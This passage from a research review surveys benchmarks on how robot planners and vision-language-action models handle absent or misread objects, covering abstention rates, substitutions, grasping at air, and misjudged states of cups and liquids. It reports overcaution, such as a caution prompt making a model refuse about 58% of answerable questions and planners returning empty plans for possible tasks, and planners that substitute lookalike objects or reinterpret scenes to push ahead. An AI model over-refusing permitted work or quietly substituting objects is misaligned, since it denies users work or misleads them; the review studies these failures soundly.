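For five larger models, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the outputs that named no absent object were refusals or empty plans, as all of them should have been for an impossible task. Under contradictions, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but below 20% for Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large. When only one needed object was missing, no model exceeded 20%. In that condition, four out of five of the Gemini 2.0 Flash outputs that named no absent object still set goals, even though the table shows almost no hallucination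 for this model.

Some of those goals may be reasonable. If the soap is missing, a robot could still load the clothes and then report that it found no soap. The benchmark counts that as a failure, so the figures for removed objects probably overstate how badly the planners did. The same behaviour is harder to excuse under contradictions, where every object the task needs is absent.

### Pictures and feedback

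The main experiments used written lists, but Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three small VLMs a picture of the scene, the list, or both. Gemma-3-12B named 36.7% of the distractors with the picture alone, 33.0% with the list alone and 24.1% with both. The other two models also named the most distractors with the picture alone and the fewest with both.

A real robot may gain less from combining the image and the list. The benchmark supplied the list as a second, reliable source of information. A robot would normally have to derive the list from its own camera image, so a mistake in reading the image would also appear in the list. The comparison also covers only distractors, because the other mismatches would have required new pictures from the simulator.

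The researchers then tried to correct the plans. They asked the model for a revision, telling it either that its plan was inconsistent with the scene or which objects the scene did not contain. The more specific message nearly eliminated distractors, with Qwen-14B's rate falling from 72.7% to 0.3%. When the task contradicted the scene, the same message reduced the share of missing objects that Qwen-14B named from 70.7% to 42.4%. Gemma-2-9B still named 34.7% and Llama-3-8B 25.4%.

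The small models apparently could remove an invented object when the rest of the plan worked without it, as with a printer, but often failed when the whole plan depended on the object, as a laundry plan does on a washing machine. Software that can name the invented objects has already compared the plan with the list, so it could reject the plan without asking the model to revise it.

### Abstention on robot photographs

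*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on photographs. Its benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 1,250 images from five datasets used in robotics research and 6,069 instructions, none of which a robot should carry out as given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first listed the visible objects in each image and suggested some absent ones. Fixed rules then chose objects for each of eight categories, and templates turned them into instructions.

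In one category of tasks, the requested object is missing from the scene. In others, several objects fit the description ("the wooden block"), the requested state already holds ("turn off the monitor" when it is off), or the robot lacks the necessary sense ("does the orange smell bad?"). GPT-5.4 Mini classified each reply as proposing an action or abstaining, and its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 replies.

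| Model | Abstained, all instructions | Abstained, missing object | Abstained, ambiguous object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

Models scored highest on missing objects, at 41.3% on average, although GPT-5.4 scored higher on contradictory instructions (29.0%) than on missing objects. Size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, where the full model, Mini and Nano all abstained on 12% to 15% of instructions. ER 1.6, the table's only model built for robots, abstained less often than three of the general-purpose models.

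The rates measure what the planners do by default, not what they can do. Each model was instructed to say what it would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented", and the prompt never mentioned abstention. However, the missing objects were unusually easy to reject, because Yeke and colleagues asked for ones that would be surprising in the scene, such as a rubber duck. In image tests, models invented an object more often when it fit the scene, so the abstention rate for a missing kettle in a kitchen would probably be lower than 41.3%.

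Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its results seem to conflict. It abstained on three quarters of the requests for missing objects in photographs, but in *HEAL* it named about half of the single objects that the researchers had removed. The choice of objects may explain much of the difference, since a laundry task suggests a washing machine even when the list doesn't include one, while nothing about a desk suggests a rubber duck. The errors can also have different causes. Poor vision can't explain the failures in *HEAL*, where the planners had a correct list, but a planner working from a photograph may fail because it misreads the picture or doesn't decline the task.

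Neither score reliably detects the shower plan. *HEAL* does not count it because the shower exists. RoboAbstention's judge counts a reply as abstaining if it proposes a different action "instead" of the requested one, so a planner that said it would turn on the shower instead could pass.

### How planners justified going ahead

GPT-5.4 failed to abstain 5,289 times. To see why, Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each wrong reply and sort the descriptions into groups. In the largest group, with 964 replies, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily among several possible targets.

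The next two groups are closest to object hallucination. In "overconfident grounding" (702 replies), the model treated an uncertain object as clearly seen. In "invented target" (430), it made up a specific object, such as a red card beside a box, and described handing it over. The boundary between these groups is vague, and a single small model sorted the replies, so their total is more informative than either count. Together they contain 1,132 replies, about a fifth of the failures.

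The model made substitutions in these tests too, choosing a lookalike in 90 replies, such as a toy apple when the user wanted a real one. In a related group of 105 replies, it reinterpreted the scene to make the task possible. One reply treated a bowl as a candle and a nearby can as a source of matches, then described lighting the candle.

Not every failure would be dangerous. In 287 replies, the model proposed to look for the object and pick it up once found. A robot that can move would often be right to do this, because an object missing from one picture may still be in the room. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation test, therefore requires an agent to explore before reporting that a target was not found.

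### More reasoning, fewer refusals

Yeke and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Mini at four levels of reasoning and found that with more reasoning, it abstained less often from tasks that were impossible because an object was missing. Its abstention rate for these tasks fell from 12.7% without reasoning to 9.4%, 7.0% and 4.6% as the level increased. Its overall abstention rate rose slightly, from 14.2% without reasoning to 14.8% at the lowest reasoning level, mainly because the model more often recognised that it lacked a sense such as smell, but fell to 9.8% at the highest level.

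In *HEAL*, Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors with thinking on when tasks involved distractors or synonyms, where a correct plan exists, but more when they involved removed objects or contradictions, where none does. Reasoning seems to help the model find a way to complete the task, whether or not a legitimate one exists.

The written reasoning of smaller models supports this. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, then that the task implied one and it should probably include it. Such text doesn't necessarily reveal what produced the answer, but here the model had the right information and gave reasons to disregard it.

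*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in robots that answer questions about a building. Its benchmark pairs 1,636 questions that a robot can answer with 1,636 that it can't, such as what a teddy bear is made of when there is no teddy bear. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B abstained on 21.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary version. Judging by the precision figures, the reasoning version also refused fewer answerable questions, about 2% instead of 4%. It therefore seems more willing to answer in general, rather than worse at telling which questions it can answer. However, the smallest Qwen3-VL model abstained slightly more with reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed.

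In this study, people abstained on 91.2% of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8%.

### What it costs to ask for caution

Since the default prompt did not mention abstention, Yeke and colleagues tried prompts that did. One listed the situations in which the planner should abstain, and another added an example of each. On a subset of 1,000 tasks, the list and examples together raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6%, and that of GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%.

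The gain is large, but the subset contained no valid instructions, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The prompt also described the categories that the benchmark tests, so it may work less well on other kinds of problems.

The paired questions of Wu and colleagues show what such caution can cost. A prompt encouraging Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 28.6% to 75.9%, while the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Because the two kinds of question are equally common, these figures give the share of answerable questions that it refused:

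$$0.759 \times \frac{1-0.568}{0.568} \approx 58\%$$

The same calculation gives about 9% without the prompt. Overall accuracy hardly changed (60.0% without the prompt, 59.1% with it), so the model abstained more often but was no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. A more detailed prompt made another system, which explores a building before answering, abstain on almost every question.

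These were small or older models answering questions, and a recent planner may distinguish the cases better. But until someone also tests the cautious prompt on valid instructions, we can't tell from the 93.6% figure whether ER 1.6 would remain useful with that prompt.

Planners sometimes return empty plans for possible tasks, even when nobody has asked them to be cautious. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions without changing the task, for example by asking for bread to be heated without mentioning the microwave. People checked that each short version was still clear and possible. Across six planning systems, mostly built on older models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, empty plans became 54% more common and task success fell by about 20%. An empty plan is therefore weak evidence that a planner noticed something missing, but *HEAL* gives credit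 for an empty plan whether or not the planner noticed.

### A test with newer models

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer their makers' newest models, and Google DeepMind has replaced ER 1.6 with ER 2. The most recent evidence on abstention in planning comes from *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, August 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in a simulated kitchen. The instruction was to make chicken soup with salt, pepper and carrot, but the kitchen had no carrot. The VLM wrote subgoals, and separate software turned each one into robot arm movements.

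In one version, the prompt included instructions to explore for missing items and halt if the task proved impossible. GPT-5.5 halted correctly in 3 of 20 runs and Gemini in 5 of 20. They also kept writing subgoals that involved the carrot, on average 4.95 and 3.55 times per run. A halt counted as correct only if the robot had already inspected the refrigerator, both sides of the cabinet and the pot. This requirement was not in the prompt, so the models may have stopped more often than these figures suggest.

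The second version separated the search from the cooking. At first, the robot could only take actions such as opening doors and picking up objects. The same VLM then had to choose between planning the meal, searching further and halting. GPT-5.5 now halted correctly in 19 of 20 runs and Gemini in 16. In 40 runs where the soup was possible, GPT-5.5 halted wrongly once and Gemini never did.

These models evidently could recognise that the carrot was missing, but they rarely stopped while writing a plan. However, the kitchen test has only one missing object, and the simulation reported every visible object correctly. A VLM that mistook an orange bottle for a carrot could pass the checkpoint with false evidence.

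### What a written plan leaves out

No robot carried out the plans in *HEAL* or RoboAbstention, so their error rates are not accident rates. In the soup experiment, the software rejected every subgoal that named the invented carrot, because the name matched no known object. It did this before planning any motion, so the error wasted time but did not move the arm.

Looking up each object before moving would not catch a substitution. The shower, the toy apple and the bowl used in place of a candle are all real, so a detector can locate them and a motion planner can find a path to them. For systems that use this check, the wrong real object may therefore be more physically dangerous than an invented one, although most of the scores in these studies measure invention or abstention.

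A written plan doesn't show where the gripper would go, how hard it would press, or whether the robot would detect that it had closed on nothing. A VLA may also move where a text planner would have declined the task. *ConflictVLA-Bench* measures whether VLAs act on impossible tasks, with and without a prompt to check the task's premises. It pairs each impossible task with the possible task it came from, to test whether the prompt also stops the robot from doing tasks it can do.

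## Robot-arm trials of grasping when the target is absent

Most evidence on how VLAs handle a missing target comes from simulation, with a few small trials of related errors on real arms. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the salad dressing from a simulated task that VLAs normally do well, "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air.

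### The missing salad dressing

The task comes from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which most VLA developers report scores. A model learns each task from recorded demonstrations, and the standard test repeats the same tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly. A model can therefore score above 90% by learning where the objects usually are.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing in the same task with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before and picked up the dressing. They also moved target objects away from their usual positions. The open model OpenVLA and π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, failed once the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5 kept succeeding until about 0.4.

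Zhou and colleagues give only one illustrated example of removing the target, which shows that a VLA can grasp at nothing but not how often it does. Their main experiments, with 50 runs per task, varied the look and position of objects, the wording, the task and the background, but kept a target in the scene. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised their movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from the same group, repeats the observation but adds that it doesn't by itself establish memorisation.

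### Instructions that name something absent

*ConflictVLA-Bench*, from September 2026, gives a rate for a slightly different situation. It leaves the LIBERO scenes unchanged but rewrites the instructions so that they contradict themselves, name something absent, assume a false position or ask for something physically impossible. Each of the 1,413 conflicting instructions appears with and without a prompt to check the premises, making 2,826 tasks. Eight VLAs attempted every task from five starting states, and also the original, valid tasks from the same states for comparison.

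When the instruction named an absent object, the models still completed the original task in 64.3% of runs on average, compared with about 90% for valid instructions. OpenVLA had the lowest rate with absent objects, at 32.0%, and its faster successor OpenVLA-OFT had the highest, at 79.0%.

The original object was still on the table, so the robot was not grasping at empty air. When asked for an absent object, it moved the familiar one instead, much as a planner in the earlier tests substituted a toy apple for a real one. In some of the tasks only the destination was absent, so the robot picked up the right object.

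Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, checked whether the arm would stay still. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, on a LIBERO kitchen scene and gave it six instructions naming absent objects. They counted the arm as still if it moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed no task. It never stayed still in 200 runs, and in 63.5% of them it completed a task that was possible in the scene.

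When given an empty instruction, all six models that Jang and colleagues tested moved the robot in every run, and π0.5 completed one of the kitchen tasks in 94.0% of its runs. The researchers attribute this to the training data. Every demonstration pairs an instruction with a completed task, and some developers also cut out the moments when the robot stands still, so the model gets no examples of holding still.

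Training examples that teach a robot when not to move help only if they cover the right kind of instruction. Jang and colleagues trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or random text, and it then completed no tasks on such inputs. But it still moved every time an instruction named an absent object, and completed a task in 66% to 70% of those runs. It had apparently learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to compare an instruction with the scene. *Leap-VLA* (2026) addresses this more directly by training on instructions that name an object absent from the scene, with no movement as the correct action, and reports that this partly solves the problem.

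### Why a failed task is not a refusal

In about a third of the absent-object runs in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, the robot did not complete the original task. It may still have reached for the same object as usual and dropped it, though a table of success rates would make the run look cautious. *ConflictVLA-Bench* calls this failed persistence, meaning that the robot's movements are still directed at the task but do not complete it.

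To look for it, they selected pairs in which the model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the conflicting one, then compared the two movements:

$$\text{approach} = \frac{A_{\text{conflict}}}{A_{\text{valid}}} \qquad \text{similarity} = e^{-D/10\text{ cm}} \qquad \text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{conflict}}}{I_{\text{valid}}}$$

Here $A$ is how much closer the gripper came to the original target than it was at the start. $D$ is the average gap between the two paths after software aligns them, and $I$ is the average size of the motion commands. Approach and suppression can't go below 0 or above 1.

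Suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from a bowl. It comes within 2 cm of the bowl with the valid instruction and within 12 cm with the conflicting one, so the approach score is 28/38, or 0.74. If the two paths are 4 cm apart on average, their similarity is 0.67. If the commands are 80% as large as usual, the suppression score is 0.2. A robot that refused would stay still, scoring 0 for approach and 1 for suppression.

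The table gives the averages for failed runs of five of the models, with all four kinds of conflict combined.

| Model | Share of runs that failed | Approach | Similarity over first 20 actions | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.7% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| π0-FAST | 50.2% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| π0 | 41.6% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 34.9% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| π0.5 | 23.0% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

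Even when they failed, the robots typically covered well over half of their usual approach, with commands not much smaller than normal. OpenVLA's arm covered 69% of the usual approach on average, although OpenVLA failed most often and would look the most cautious of the five by success rate alone.

The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look, because both runs start from the same position and their paths can't be far apart after only 20 actions. A comparison with a run on a different valid task would show how much similarity to expect by chance, but the researchers don't report one. The failures also vary widely around the averages. In a quarter of each model's failures, the arm completed at least 90% of its usual approach, but in others it must have completed far less, so the researchers don't classify every failure as persistence.

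### A prompt to check the premises

Prompts that described when to abstain had a large effect on the planners in RoboAbstention. The VLAs in *ConflictVLA-Bench* responded less predictably when told to check the premises and hold back if they found a conflict. With this instruction, four of the eight models approached the original target less than they did without it, and four reduced the size of their commands more. No model changed in the intended direction on all the movement measures.

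For two models, the prompt reduced success with valid instructions more than it reduced completion of the original task under conflicting instructions. The drops were 38.8 and 20.8 percentage points for π0-FAST, and 20.2 and 5.4 points for OpenVLA. A robot builder who looked only at the results for conflicting instructions would count the prompt as an improvement.

Jang and colleagues got a similar result with the sentence "if no task is given do not move", which didn't stop any of their six models from moving the robot. For most of the models, the sentence changed which unrequested task the robot carried out. Adding it to valid instructions cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, from 75.5% to 1.0%. The researchers infer that the models treated the sentence as part of a task description rather than as a condition for starting a task. Instruct-Verify-and-Act, a training method,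 instead teaches a VLA to point out an instruction's false premise in words before it moves.

### Carrying on with an empty gripper

Once the gripper has closed on nothing, a robot could still notice and stop. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, from October 2026, examines what VLAs do instead. Its researchers divide state hallucination into three errors:

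- Grasp: the gripper closes in free space without touching the target. If it touches the object and slips, this doesn't count.
- Transport: after a failed grasp, the closed gripper travels towards the destination without the object.
- Place: the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

The researchers tested OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 on tasks in simulated kitchens. The target was present throughout, so the results don't show how often a robot grasps at an absent object. They do show what can happen after an empty grasp, which would also occur if the robot reached for an absent object. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome before and after the researchers applied their remedy.

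| Outcome | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| Grasp error | 70.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% | 22.9% |
| Transport error | 38.0% | 20.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Place error | 16.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Task completed | 26.0% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 54.3% |

Before the remedy was applied, OpenVLA moved its empty gripper towards the destination in more than a third of its runs. π0.5 also often closed its gripper on air but seldom then moved towards the destination. The two models had different tasks, so the gap may be due to the tasks as much as the models. OpenVLA sometimes recovered from a failed grasp, completing the task in 10% of runs despite a state hallucination.

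The researchers also examined the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next action. Attention was concentrated on the gripper and the target in successful runs, but more of it was on the background just before an error. This correlation does not show which caused the other. Poor attention may misdirect the arm, or an arm already in the wrong place may change what the model attends to.

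They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal signals as a combination of 4,096 features, with only 100 active at a time. For each feature $j$, they compared its average peak activity in three groups of runs:

$$s_j = m_j^{\text{hallucinated failure}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_j^{\text{clean success}} + m_j^{\text{other failure}}\right)$$

The comparison has to include other failures because a feature could otherwise score highly just by being active whenever anything goes wrong. The researchers scored features separately for image regions such as the gripper and the target. In the examples they show, the high-scoring features became active around the moment of the false grasp, not throughout the run.

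The remedy, SOUL, fine-tunes the VLA to weaken five of these features and strengthen five that accompany success. The table shows a large effect. The percentages are consistent with 50 runs for each version of OpenVLA and 105 for each version of π0.5, which would mean that the number of OpenVLA runs with a state hallucination fell from 35 to 22. Simply training the models away from their recorded failures made the results worse, with OpenVLA hallucinating in 84% of runs and completing no tasks.

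Most of the benefit came from weakening the features linked to failure. Without the part of the method that strengthens success features, the average rate of state hallucination across the two models was 36.8%, compared with 33.5% for the full method and 55.0% for the original models. This result is better evidence than the correlation is that the features contribute to the error, although fine-tuning may also have changed other things in the model. The method also eliminated about 11% of the behaviour that was good before.

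The researchers repeated the test on a real Franka arm, with 50 runs across the two models. Successes without a state hallucination rose by 20 percentage points on average, and failures with a state hallucination fell by 22 points. With so few runs, each change amounts to at most about eleven runs.

The researchers describe state hallucination as a false belief about the object, but they identify it only from the robot's movements. By that criterion, an arm that went through a learned sequence of grasping, carrying and releasing without checking anything would also count as hallucinating.

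### Seeing an absent object or repeating a motion

A robot that reaches for a missing bottle may have wrongly detected one, as VLMs do when objects that usually appear with bottles are in view. Alternatively, the familiar scene or instruction may trigger a learned motion whether or not the model detects a bottle. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) did roughly the opposite of Zhou and colleagues, leaving the target in place but masking it in the camera images. Six models still completed 81% to 93% of their tasks, compared with 93% to 99% normally. These averages include partial masks and masks that covered the object for only part of the run, so a brief view may sometimes have been enough. Success fell to between 16% and 72% when the mask covered the gripper or the point of contact instead, so the models evidently depended more on seeing the gripper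 than on seeing the target.

A model can also detect the object's real position and still send the arm elsewhere. In the swapped-object test from *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, five VLAs kept returning to the target's old position. A sixth, π0.5, did better but still reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 runs. Its arm usually went to the old position, even though attention from the object's name was about six times as strong on the moved object as on the average part of the image.

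The researchers then blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the motion of π0.5. In the first, the model matches the name to an object in the image, and in the second, the words affect the action directly. On a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The direct route therefore pulled the arm towards the remembered place. With the direct route blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes, which explains why ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

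Real arms behave similarly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to request a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 still went for the original object in 80.8% of trials, and GR00T N1.7 did so in 94.2%. Yet simple classifiers could identify the newly requested object from the models' internal signals.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the object names in instructions for simulated tasks with random nouns, which is close to asking for something absent. The wording mattered more when the scene didn't already determine what to do. π0.5's success at the original task fell only from 98.2% to 96.6% when each scene had its own task, but from 98.0% to 81.5% when ten tasks shared one scene.

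In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed π0.5's tasks, mostly in ways that required a different motion, and compared 381 runs with the movements it had learned. The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of runs, and did what the changed task required or came close in 27%. When the researchers moved a target by 10 cm, the arm adjusted. They also swapped two objects and then shifted the one now in the target's usual place. In all nine runs, the arm followed that wrong object to its shifted position. The arm seems to rely on memory for the task and the approximate place, and then on vision to guide the gripper to whatever is there.

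How much a model relies on remembered places depends on its training data. Chen and colleagues compared two models on a real UR5e arm, each trained on 400 demonstrations. One model's demonstrations paired the same instruction with different layouts, and it succeeded at unfamiliar positions in 35 of 40 trials, while the other succeeded in 3. All these trials used open models, most of them fine-tuned on narrow sets of demonstrations. A VLA with more varied training, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 may have had, could rely less on remembered places.

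### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these experiments rules out false detection of an absent target. The target stayed on the table in the masking and swapping tests, and Zhou and colleagues removed it but did not examine the model's internal signals.

A better test would combine the two approaches by removing the salad dressing and then blocking each route in π0.5 in turn. If the model was wrongly matching the name to something in the picture, blocking the route through the image should stop the arm from grasping at the empty place. If it was recalling a place from the words, the arm should still grasp there when the image route is blocked, but stop when the direct route is blocked.

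This wouldn't work for models such as OpenVLA-OFT, whose motion follows the scene and hardly depends on the instruction. To test those, the experimenter could leave the usual place empty and put something easily mistaken for the dressing elsewhere on the table. The arm would be responding to the camera image if it went to the lookalike, and repeating a motion if it went to the empty place. The experimenter would have to show that the model's vision system confuses the lookalike with the dressing, because otherwise a reach for the empty place would prove little.

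### What could go wrong physically

Grasping at air is usually harmless in itself, but the robot may hit something in the way or do something dangerous next. None of these trials measured injury or damage, and Jang and colleagues note that their tasks included nothing hazardous, so the harms have to be inferred from the robots' movements.

If the arm is repeating a motion, it will go to the usual place and may grip whatever is there. In the simulations that was soup, but in a kitchen it could be a knife, a hot pan or someone's hand. The tracking that Chen and colleagues observed makes this worse, because the gripper may still reach an object that has moved slightly. But the location is predictable, so a separate sensor could check it before the arm moves. A sharper camera wouldn't help much, since π0.5 often went to the wrong place after finding the right one.

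If the arm is responding to a false detection, it could reach anywhere that something resembles the target, so the dangerous area is harder to fence off. In that case, better vision should reduce the risk, but it wouldn't prevent the invalid motions that Soh and Lim derived for policies with perfect perception.

Either case could lead to two harms. A robot asked for a medicine that isn't on the shelf may hand over the one it usually fetches, and the person may not notice the substitution. A robot that carries on after an empty grasp may start the next step with the object still in place. It could lower a heavy pot onto a glass it was supposed to have cleared away.

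## Pouring trials and tests of unnoticed hazards

A robot can try again if its gripper closes on nothing, but it can't undo a spill. Before it pours, it has to be right about at least five things.

| What must be true | Example of a mistake | Kind of error | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup is there | Reporting a cup on an empty table | Fabrication | Liquid lands on the table |
| The cup is upright and open | Treating an upside-down or lidded cup as ready to fill | Error of state | Liquid runs off the cup |
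| The cup has room | Taking a full cup for an empty one | Error of state | The cup overflows |
| The source holds what the robot expects | Taking vinegar for water | Naming error | Someone gets the wrong liquid |
| A spill would harm nothing nearby | Overlooking a power strip next to the cup | Omission | A small spill becomes dangerous |

In a state error, the model finds the right object but misjudges its condition. This category is broader than state hallucination, in which a VLA carries on after a failed step. State errors can also overlap with fabrication and omission. A model that mistakes an empty bottle for a full one has in effect fabricated the liquid, and one that overlooks the water in a full glass has omitted it.

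Some conditions can also change during the pour. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which general-purpose models operate robots, includes a task of pouring from a bottle into a cup. After the software reports that the arm has finished moving, the model still has to check in the next image that the gripper holds the bottle and that the bottle's opening is above the cup. In the one episode described, Kimi K3 sent 27 requests to the robot and ran out of time before completing the pour.

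### A mug of milk that looks upside down

In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied scenes whose appearance is misleading. Their main example is a mug full of milk, whose white surface resembles the base of an upside-down mug. A model asked to put a straw in it recognizes the mug but misjudges its state, so it plans to flip the mug over first, which would spill the milk. The opposite mistake would lead a robot to pour onto the base of an upside-down mug.

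In a pilot with 30 such cases, GPT-5.4 failed on nearly 40%. The full benchmark, published in August 2026, has 904 photographs, many of them from websites such as Reddit. Models answered a true-or-false question and an open question about each photograph, and wrote action plans for 107 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the open answers and the plans using a written explanation of each scene, and was over 93% accurate in a trial. The table shows some of the 27 model configurations.

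| Model | True-or-false questions | Open questions | Action plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4% | 58.8% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 56.4% | 55.8% | 57.0% |
| Average of 10 closed configurations | 62.6% | 61.6% | 44.7% |
| Average of 17 open configurations | 54.5% | 48.4% | 29.1% |

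GPT-5.4 got about 41% of the questions wrong, close to its failure rate in the pilot, but 54% of its plans failed. Part of that difference may come from the choice of pictures, because the planning tasks use only a few of them. With 107 tasks, small gaps between models also mean little, such as GPT-5.4's two-plan lead over GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash leads by much more, but a related model graded many of the answers and drafted the questions, which people then revised.

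The researchers chose pictures for their misleading appearance, so the scores don't measure how often a model would misread an ordinary kitchen. Of the benchmark's five causes of misleading appearance, unusual viewpoints were the hardest for the models. Plans for scenes seen from these viewpoints succeeded about 32 percentage points less often than plans for scenes with unclear boundaries between objects. The earlier image tests did not vary viewing angle systematically. A camera on a robot's wrist often has an unusual viewpoint.

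Yang and colleagues also sorted the errors of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. In 46% of them, the model overlooked the relevant visual details or relied on the wrong ones. In another 34%, it picked out the right details but connected them wrongly, such as by mistaking a shadow on a hippo for black straps. The remaining 21% were mistakes about the layout of the scene, such as mistaking a wall for a floor in a rotated picture. A sharper camera would probably help most with the first group.

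Planning accuracy rose by 11 points on average for three closed models when a prompt told them to inspect the details, relate the objects to each other and then work out the physical state. The prompt made no difference for three open models. Fine-tuning raised the planning accuracy of five open models by 18 points on average, but 600 of the 1,000 training images came from the same collection as the test images. No robot carried out any of the plans, so the spilled milk is inferred from a written step.

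### Finding glasses and identifying liquids

Models seem likely to miss transparent glasses. In *Shaken, Not Stirred*, Gajdošech, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with cameras on a humanoid robot. They compared three general detectors, which draw boxes around whatever object a user names, with a smaller detector they trained on 7,700 images of six kinds of drinking glass.

The best general detector, YOLO-World, found drinking glasses almost as well as the specialised one, with an average recall of 0.84 against 0.85. Its average precision was lower, at 0.71 against 0.79. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and also reflect how well the boxes fit. The general detectors tended to mistake any rounded container for a drinking glass, including bottles and metal cans. They were also bad at telling the six kinds apart, with YOLO-World's precision at 0.19 against 0.72 for the specialised detector.

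For these detectors, wrong names were a bigger problem than missed glasses. A wrong name could still cause a spill if it led a robot to pour into a closed can. The test doesn't compare glasses with mugs, though, and a VLM that answers in text may make different errors.

Liquids are harder to recognise than their containers. In *Learning to Segment Liquids in Real-world Images*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) outlined 14 kinds of liquid in 5,000 photographs. They scored models by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct outline, divided by the total area the two cover. SAM 3, a general model for outlining objects, scored 16% when given the names of the liquids. The best model trained on the photographs averaged 59%, with 76% for water, 69% for milk and only 16% for tea.

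These scores depend on both finding a liquid and naming it correctly. A perfect outline of tea scores zero if the model labels it as coffee, so SAM 3 may have found much more liquid than its 16% score suggests. The outline is enough for a robot checking whether a cup has room, but a robot choosing between two open bottles also needs the name.

A robot can also pick the wrong source when the label is clearly visible. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a can of Coke, Sprite or Fanta with a real robot arm. The cans had the same shape. The training data contained 20 demonstrations for one drink and one for each of the others, and the robot made mistakes when asked for the drinks with only one demonstration.

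The arm seems to reach for the familiar object even when the instruction names another. In simulations, when Fang and colleagues removed the object that three VLAs had practised with and left the instruction unchanged, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of runs, up from 39.0%. A household robot that had mostly poured from one bottle might therefore reach for it when someone asked for another. The trial with the cans involved no pouring, so it is also an inference that a robot would pour the wrong drink.

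### Judging how much a cup holds

A robot has to judge quantities of liquid to avoid an overflow or to check its own work. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 VLMs on frames from 384 videos covering volume, number, length and size. The quantity changes in half of the videos. In the rest, only the appearance changes, as when someone pours water into a glass of a different shape. The researchers asked the models whether the amount was the same and, if not, which was larger.

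The models' accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. Six people who answered a sample of the questions got 98% right. Models that did well when the quantity stayed the same tended to do badly when it changed, because many tended to answer "the same" whatever happened. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images, more than 70% of the answers were still "the same", which suggests a language prior.

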